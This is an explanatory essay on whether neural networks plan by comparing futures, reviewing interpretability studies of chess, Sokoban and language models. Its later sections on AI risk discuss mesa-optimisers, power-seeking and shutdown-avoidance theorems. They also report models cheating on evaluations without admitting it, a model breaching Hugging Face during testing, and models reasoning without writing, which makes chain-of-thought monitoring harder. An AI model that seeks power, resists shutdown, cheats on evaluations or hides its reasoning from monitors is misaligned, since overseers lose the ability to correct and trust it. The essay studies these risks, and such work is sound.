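The chess program Leela normally searches a tree of positions with the help of a neural network. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search to test whether it looks ahead when picking a move. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move at the square where the piece would land. They used puzzles that the network solves but a weaker network does not.

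In puzzles with a single best line, a probe predicted the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, before the network had played the first move and the opponent had replied.

Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position so that the best first move changed. They then copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original one, one square at a time. In the middle layers, copying the activations for the square where move 3 ends disrupted the network's choice of move 1 unusually strongly. They also found a component that carries information from that square to the square where move 1 ends. When they blocked it, the network became less likely to play the right move.

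The probe provides evidence of content, and the interventions provide evidence of guidance. The component also provides some evidence of computation, because it passes information from a later move to an earlier one. These results suggest that the network represents one line of moves, but they don't show that it compares several. A network that represents only the best continuation has either done something like a single rollout or recognised a familiar combination of moves.

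In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz found that the network can use information about moves as late as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though this depends heavily on the position. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one line of play. Also in 2025, Elias Sandmann and colleagues read out a ranking of moves from every layer, as if each were the last. The ranking kept changing until late in the network, and in some puzzles a middle layer ranked the right move first but later layers ranked another move above it.

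Leela's network therefore seems to represent several candidate moves and at least some of what follows them. It is less clear whether the network compares the moves by their consequences, because their ranking would also change if different layers applied different rules of thumb.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence that a trained network compares futures comes from a small agent that plays Sokoban. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced its design in 2019. They gave it no world model or search procedure and trained it only by rewarding progress on the puzzles. The network is recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one step to the next, and it runs its layers several times before each move. It solved more puzzles when it had extra computing steps before its first move, as we would expect if it used them to plan.

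In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's plans by training simple probes. For every square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form a map of the agent's plan.

The map was often largely complete before the agent moved, and it became more accurate as the network kept running. The plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the squares where they had to go, with several parts growing at once. In some puzzles the map first showed a plan that couldn't work, and the network changed the plan before the agent carried it out. These changes are evidence that the network computed the plan, because a plan it had looked up would not need to grow or be repaired.

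To test for guidance, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed its activations by adding the probes' pattern for the long route, and the agent usually took that route instead.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own version of the agent in 2024, with about 1.3 million parameters. They could also predict its future actions with probes and control them by changing its activations. In difficult positions the agent sometimes walked in circles, which gave the network more steps to compute before it committed to a push.

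In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Certain groups of activations represent moving in a particular direction from a particular square, and other parts of the network extend these into paths. The strength of the activations works like a value, determining when the network abandons a path and which of two competing branches it keeps.

Training has therefore given this network several lines, a way to score them and a way to choose between them. The choice resembles the competition in the systems that Sloman calls proto-deliberative, where the stronger response suppresses the weaker. But here the competitors are multi-step paths that the network has built for this puzzle, so it does compare branching futures. It handles each box separately, whereas a chess program would work through a series of whole boards. All its branches are choice branches, because every move in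 Sokoban has only one possible result.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In language models, researchers look for words the model will need later, rather than future moves on a board. Rhyming couplets are convenient because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and a good writer would choose it before starting the second line.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They broke its activations into features, each of which tends to be active for one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it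 wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would write a line that led to it.

The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model did more than swap the last word. It held two candidate endings at once, and the stronger one shaped the line. By our definition, this is more than a next-step agent does but less than comparing two futures. The candidates were single words, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model worked out a line for each before choosing one.

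Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, to turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with each word, then added the difference between the two averages to its activations at a single point near the end of the first line.

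This usually changed the rhyme. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did, and the words leading up to it often changed too. One couplet began "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B continued it with a line that started "Soaring above" and ended in "sing". With the rhyme changed to *-ight*, the line still started "Soaring above" but then turned to "a golden light".

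In a further test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the first line was gone. The earlier words in the second line had therefore made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

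### Encoding a rhyme and using it

Other experiments suggest this conclusion is too strong. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes trained on the next word's position. But in ordinary text, predictions of a word eight places ahead were no better than guesses from word frequencies.

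Ma and Rui then ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the activations at the line break from one run into the other. If the model used the rhyme stored there, it should switch to the other rhyme. Gemma-3-27B did so in up to 63% of attempts. The largest Qwen and Llama models hardly ever did, although the probes could detect the rhyme there. When Ma and Rui instead copied the activations at the last word of the first line, those two models switched consistently.

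Most of these models choose a rhyme using the word they have to rhyme with. The line break also contains information about the rhyme, but they don't depend on it. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break about halfway through the network's layers, and copying the output of five components had most of the effect of copying everything at the line break. The exact percentage is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each, but the difference between the models is large enough to trust.

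This also affects how to interpret the results of Maar and colleagues, who used whichever position and layer worked best for each model. According to Ma and Rui, the best position for most models was the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is a little like changing the word itself, so the results show that the required sound affects the whole second line, but not that the model chose a word to end on.

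Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if one of its internal representations meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or idea (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If it would have written "is" next without that representation, it has planned forwards but not backwards.

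Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhymes. But the earlier words in the new second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word, the models were as likely to complete the original second line with the new rhyme as they were to complete the changed one with it.

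Hanna and Ameisen also traced how the larger models found a rhyme. The models wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first line. In a few couplets the planning was more specific, though it extended only a few words ahead. For instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

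Hanna and Ameisen's result conflicts with that of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models and found that the models' lines do prepare for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues used many lines for each of ten rhymes and compared the models with a chance level. Hanna and Ameisen compared changed lines with original ones, and their method of finding rhyme features missed some. A weak tendency to prepare for a rhyme could therefore appear in one test and not in the other. Both results are compatible with models that lean towards suitable words without having settled on an ending.

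### Small words and short programs

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning over shorter distances. In one task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it must already represent "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

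The larger model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed such features, the model made more mistakes with "an". When they strengthened such features in cases where a model had failed, answers improved drastically, even for some of the smaller models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default.

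The same models also plan the verb in problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where they need "is" because the answer is 1. This is evidence against the explanation that they simply treat "an accountant" as one long word. Some smaller models get the number right and still write "there are 1 dog". They can compute the answer but don't use it early enough to choose the verb.

The same model may plan one piece of text and improvise another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested the roughly 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. They count it as planning if a feature that promotes a later word is already active, and if suppressing that feature removes the later word and changes the next word and others in between. They call it improvisation if such a feature matters only just before the word appears.

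To complete the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The model had no plan by this definition, because features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to") combined. A good rhyme therefore doesn't show that a model planned it.

On 60 short programming problems that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the rest. In one problem, the program has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is numbered 1 in the programming language Python. While the model was writing a comma, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The method requires strong interventions. Some turned the output into nonsense,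 and the researchers excluded those outputs.

A version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one of the six it failed, it had two plans at once. The correct answer was the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and features for the "2" in that formula were active, but so were features for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

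This resembles the "rabbit" and "habit" case, except that the model ranked the worse of its two candidates higher. Whatever ranked them therefore did not reliably predict which formula would work. A model can have two competing candidates without predicting where either would lead.

All these models are old or small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, so larger models may well look further ahead. But larger models don't always plan more, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the rhyme stored at the line break, although a much smaller Gemma model did.

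### Two correct paths and a decoy

The rhyme experiments mostly test for a single future word. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for whole alternative paths. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths from point 1 to point 2 in networks of numbered points. The model reads each network's connections in random order. Each problem has two correct paths, such as 1-9-5-2 and 1-3-7-2, and at least one decoy of the same length that starts at 1 but never reaches 2. No two of these paths share a point other than the start or the goal.

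The model writes one of the correct paths. If it has considered only that path, its activations before it writes the first point should contain no more information about the other correct path than about the decoy.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the two by mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 if learning the first is no help in guessing the second, and 1 bit if it halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Because the activations for one problem can consist of hundreds of thousands of numbers, they first trained a program to sort them into a few hundred types, labelled with codes. They then counted how often each code occurred together with each path. If H stands for the code, their measure is

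I(H; unused correct path) / I(H; decoy)

A ratio of 1 means that the activations are equally informative about both. The study used only problems that the model solved, and tested two ways of training. The usual way is to train the model to predict the next word, or in this case the next point. The other is to train it to predict several points at once.

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
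|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next point | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several points | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Short paths have two points between the start and the goal, and long ones have four. All four ratios are above 1, so the models retained information about a correct path that they didn't write. Elimination can't easily explain this, because knowing the chosen path rules out its points equally for the unused path and the decoy.

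The sizes of the ratios are harder to interpret. A ratio of 7.6 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.1, or 0.076 against 0.01, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as absolute amounts. They also measured short and long paths differently, using a code for the whole path when it was short and averaging over its separate points when it was long. Some of the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 may come from this difference in method.

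By Sion's standard, this is evidence of content. The models may have marked every point from which they could reach the goal, as someone solving a maze might do by starting at the exit. That would include both correct paths and leave out the decoy without comparing the correct paths with each other. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second point of the answer than about the first, which suggests that the models worked backwards from the goal. The models also had nothing to gain from comparing the two correct paths, because both were equally good. No intervention tested whether the unused path affected the choice.

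This may also explain why Sion found no trace of the rejected branch. In Sion's task, that branch was the worse one, and the model did not need the places along it once it had the reward information, whereas the unused path in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' task was a correct answer that the model could have given. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained their model on 16 million problems of this type, while Gemma had only general training.

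### Short horizons in written reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They looked for early signs of where a model's reasoning would lead in two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that they had trained on 12 kinds of task. They used probes to try to predict the final answer, the next eight words (or parts of words) and the total length of the reasoning.

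In one task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list, which it does by going through the list and keeping count. Just after the trained model had processed the second-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. Although the model had the whole list from the beginning, the probe could not read the answer from its activations until it had finished counting.

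The sudden rise makes this negative result more informative than Sion's first one. The probe could read the answer once the model had it, so the result isn't due to a probe that can't detect the answer at all. The model might still have represented the answer earlier in a form that this probe couldn't read.

On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues consider this a rough impression rather than a plan, because the predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Still, when a probe's prediction had very high confidence, they could let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning. This happened on 16% of the common-sense questions and hardly affected overall accuracy.

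The other probes also found short horizons. For the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct word more than half the time for the next two words, but accuracy then fell on most tasks. The models' activations at the start predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, with two exceptions. One was the counting task, where a longer list means more counting, so the probe could succeed without detecting a plan.

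The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

| | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small ones trained on a single kind of problem | General or more broadly trained ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| How the model answers | Writes the path at once | Works through the problem in writing first |
| What the researchers looked for | A correct path that the model didn't use | The answer, next words and length of the text it did write |
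| Method | Mutual information between codes | Accuracy of trained probes |

A model that has to begin its answer immediately may start in the wrong direction unless it works out at least part of the path beforehand. This is less necessary for a model that can write out its reasoning, because it can write a step, read it and continue from there. The written text can also contain a search through alternatives, as we saw with reasoning models, so a lack of foresight at the start doesn't make such a model a next-step agent overall.

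Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found a short horizon in models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where each word depends mostly on nearby words. Information about the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten words. Both papers support the view that a network's horizon depends on its task and training.

The two sets of results conflict if either is taken as a general description of language models. Xu and colleagues found a short horizon but did not look for alternatives, so their result is not evidence that a model considers only one continuation at a time. A model could consider two possible next steps even within a very short horizon. The path-finding results come from models that did little except find paths, so they can't show that a general model keeps track of solutions it doesn't use.

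Neither paper tests whether a language model chooses by comparing futures. To test this, researchers could give a model two correct paths with different rewards, let it read the problem, and then change only the activations that represent the reward of the path it is about to reject. If the model compares the two paths, a large enough increase in that represented reward should make it switch. Bush and colleagues were able to make their Sokoban agent take another route in a similar way, but they had first found where the network stores its plans.

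## What the distinction does in arguments about AI risk

Some researchers think that AI systems that compare futures pose a risk that next-step agents and stored plans do not. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that compares futures can find courses of action that nobody trained it to take or foresaw.
2. It ranks them by its own objective, which may differ from the one its designers intended.
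3. For many objectives, courses of action that keep options open and gather resources score well.
4. The agent may therefore seek options and resources, even in situations unlike its training.

Much of this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Steve Omohundro had already proposed in 2008 that options and resources help with almost any objective, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence.

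### Optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a design that would do this was carried out by a person. The cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser.

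Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of a network. It usually produces a collection of rules of thumb, but it could produce a network that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and compare it to humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people plan for their own goals, and some decide not to have children.

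By this definition, a robot that scores ten possible movements by their immediate results is an optimiser, even though it is only a greedy next-step agent. The risk argument also requires the agent to work out what an action would lead to several steps later. The small Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied comes closer to this. It builds several paths and keeps the stronger ones, although it is debatable whether the strength of its activations counts as an explicit objective.

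Others find the definition too narrow. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that it seems to exclude humans, who do most of their optimising implicitly. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word should also cover systems, such as thermostats, that steer towards a result without searching through options. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives they worry about.

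### Proposing, promoting and acting

Oliver Sourbut's broader account divides deliberation into three steps. At the fork, the bridge robot first proposes some candidates: take Route A, take Route B or read the board. It then promotes some over others, here by scoring them 5.0, 4 and 5.8. Finally, it acts on the result by reading the board. A robot that turns left at every fork has only one candidate, so it has nothing to compare. Sourbut calls this a reaction and treats it as the limiting case of deliberation.

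Sourbut uses "control" to mean deliberation that repeats because the system survives its own actions. A thermostat is a controller that only reacts, while a parliament is one that compares proposals. A controller's power depends on how good its proposals are, how well it judges them and how many it can consider with the computation it has.

A system with one very good proposal can match a system that compares many poor ones. Sourbut's example is gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. At each step it calculates one promising change and makes it. Natural selection, by contrast, goes through enormous numbers of mostly useless variants and uses far more resources to get comparable results. So an agent that doesn't compare proposals isn't necessarily weak or harmless.

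### Does search go further than habit?

The claim that comparing futures leads to unforeseen actions rests on the idea that search works in more situations than habit does. Hubinger and colleagues support it with a simple model. Suppose an agent has to cope with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do a total amount P of optimisation, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Producing an agent that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of that total. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, while the agent can apply its whole search to whichever one it faces. The optimisation available in each situation is therefore

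(P − f(x)) / N + x

Search matters more as the world becomes more varied. Suppose training has P = 1,000 bits to divide equally among the kinds of situation an agent faces, and producing an agent that can do x bits of search uses up f(x) of them. Purely for illustration, let f(x) be x². With 2 kinds of situation, an agent without search gets 500 bits in each, and the best amount of search raises this to only 500.5. With 40 kinds, an agent without search gets 25 bits in each, but using 400 bits to produce an agent that can do 20 bits of search raises this to 600/40 + 20 = 35.

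The weak point in Hubinger and colleagues' argument is the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. Chapman objected to Ginsberg's argument against universal plans on much the same grounds, and the chess networks that play well without search support his objection. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model and don't claim that it shows how likely training is to produce search.

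Another objection is that search uses a lot of computation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that people expect explicit search with a simple objective because they like programs they can understand, and that such programs often need a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues agree that penalising computing time would favour stored rules of thumb, but they expect search to become more likely when a system can save intermediate results. Reasoning models do this whenever they write out their work. Developers now pay for that extra computation, so efficiency is a weaker reason than it once was to expect agents without search.

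Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give the claim qualified support. When the rules were unfamiliar, the searchless chess network of Mészáros and colleagues fell further behind engines that search. Agima solved far more of the larger Sokoban puzzles with imagination than without it, but the gain came from imagining one sequence of moves, not from comparing several. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did worse with a perfect simulator than without one. Search seems to handle new situations better than habit when the agent's world model still works there and the agent can recognise a good result.

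Habits can surprise designers too. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to keep hitting the same targets. It had learned to do this by trial and error, so it didn't need to imagine outcomes when it acted. Its designers could see the behavior during training, but an agent that searches when it acts may first come up with a harmful plan after its designers have finished testing.

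Recent models have taken harmful actions that nobody wanted. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models autonomously breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. But such an incident doesn't show whether a model compared several courses of action or followed the first one that came up.

### Pursuing the wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a mismatched objective with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either objective. If the agent has learned to look for red things, and someone puts it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will skilfully find its way to the furniture.

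An agent can make this mistake without searching. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical lunar lander that was trained only with red landing pads and learned which thrusters to fire based on where the red ground is. It switches between rules of thumb, yet it would steer itself competently to the wrong patch of red ground. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem without assuming anything about an agent's internal structure.

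Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and made keys scarce during training. When they later made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. The agent had no built-in search procedure, and its behaviour can be explained without one.

So agents that don't compare futures can also have unwanted objectives. Search may change how well an agent pursues such an objective. If a wall separates the lander from the red ground and none of its rules of thumb covers walls, the lander stops or crashes, whereas an agent that can plan a way around the wall reaches the red ground.

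### Keeping options open

Many objectives favour survival. Suppose Pac-Man, the video game character, can get caught by a ghost, get a cherry or get an apple, and he values one of these outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign the values. Being caught is best in two of them and a piece of fruit is best in four, so most of these objectives give him a reason to avoid the ghost. With a hundred kinds of fruit, being caught would be best in one of every 101 assignments.

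*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems based on this kind of counting. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many reward functions. It proves that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal for an agent maximizing its long-run average reward.

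These theorems are about the best possible policy, so they apply equally to an agent that looks up values in a table and one that searches. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that an agent can tend to seek power without being optimal or even trying to maximise anything. Suppose a dial with six settings controls Pac-Man, and he goes to the ghost only on setting 1. He avoids the ghost on the other five without considering any consequences. The tendency depends on the setting being able to change his choice, so a rule that always sends him to the ghost has no such tendency.

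A method of training next-step agents can be retargetable in the same way, with the reward as the setting that is changed. If it is, most of the agents it could produce would avoid the ghost without having to imagine being caught. A preference for keeping options open therefore doesn't show whether an agent compares futures.

The two kinds of agent behave differently in new situations. Suppose somebody installs an off switch that wasn't there during training. An agent that relies on cached foresight has no stored value for the switch, so it will ignore the switch or treat it like something similar. An agent that compares futures could predict that being switched off would end its chances of scoring, and act to prevent that the first time it encounters the switch. This seems to be the best reason to treat agents that compare futures as a separate risk.

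An agent's horizon limits how much this matters. Turner and colleagues point out that the preference can disappear for an agent that cares only about its next reward, because having more options later is no use to it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a machine that needs to survive only until it has fetched coffee. Broader goals give an agent reasons to pursue larger subgoals for longer. The bridge robot gives up a point to read the board before it goes through a door that locks, which is a harmless way of keeping its options open.

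It is also unclear how much we can learn about real systems by counting possible objectives. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick objectives at random, but add that it may be hard to specify one without bad incentives. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad both argued in 2024 that the case for power-seeking as a default lacks support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tries to defend what is right about the idea. It represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, with choice and chance branches, and gives the agent a randomly generated objective. In this model, power is useful for most objectives. But in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, so the result often doesn't predict what the agent will do. It is more predictive when the agent has a good chance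 of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Harmful plans and harmless searches

An agent can also do harm with a stored plan. For example, a company's agent might free disk space by following a parametrised plan that finds the folder with the oldest files and deletes it. If the oldest files on a new server are the only backups, the agent will destroy them by following the plan exactly, without comparing possible futures or seeking resources.

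Such a plan is easier to stop, however. If somebody locks the folder, the deletion fails and the plan ends. An agent that searches for ways to free disk space might instead look for an account with permission to remove the lock. Safeguards that stop a fixed plan may therefore fail against an agent that can make a new one.

Many systems that search are harmless because they can choose only from a narrow range of actions. Every option Stockfish considers is a legal chess move, however many positions it examines. More computing power would help it win, but it can't consider acquiring any. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* could choose only among short movements of its arm. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using many systems with restricted tasks instead of a single general one, which would also make training less likely to produce a mesa-optimiser.

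An agent built on a language model may have a much wider choice of actions. If it can run commands on a computer, its options include nearly anything a person could do by typing. We learn more about the risk from knowing which actions such an agent can propose, how far ahead it looks and what it counts as a good result than from knowing that it compares futures.

### Comparison that people can read

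A reasoning model may compare its options in writing before it acts. Suppose a model writes that it could ask for access to a file or use a password it has found, and that the password would be quicker. Someone who reads this can stop the model before it uses the password. They also learn which option it rejected and why, which they couldn't learn from the action alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and research organisations, calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety.

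If the comparison happens inside the network, people have to look for it in the activations. Sion's search for the rejected branch shows how hard that is, even for a researcher who designed the task and knows what the branch contains. There may also be no obvious place to look. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that we shouldn't expect a network to have a clearly distinct optimisation module.

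Written reasoning is most useful to an overseer when a model can't solve the problem without it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). A model with this ability could compare more options without writing any of them down.

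Reading a model's reasoning also helps little if the model acts from habit, because it then hasn't compared any options. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five models the institute tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in writing, and stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. The institute attributes the cheating more to the models' training than to their capability. That would fit a learned habit of taking shortcuts, but the models could also have weighed the shortcut against the honest method internally. To prevent the cheating, developers would have to change the habit in the first case and the way the model scores its options in the second.
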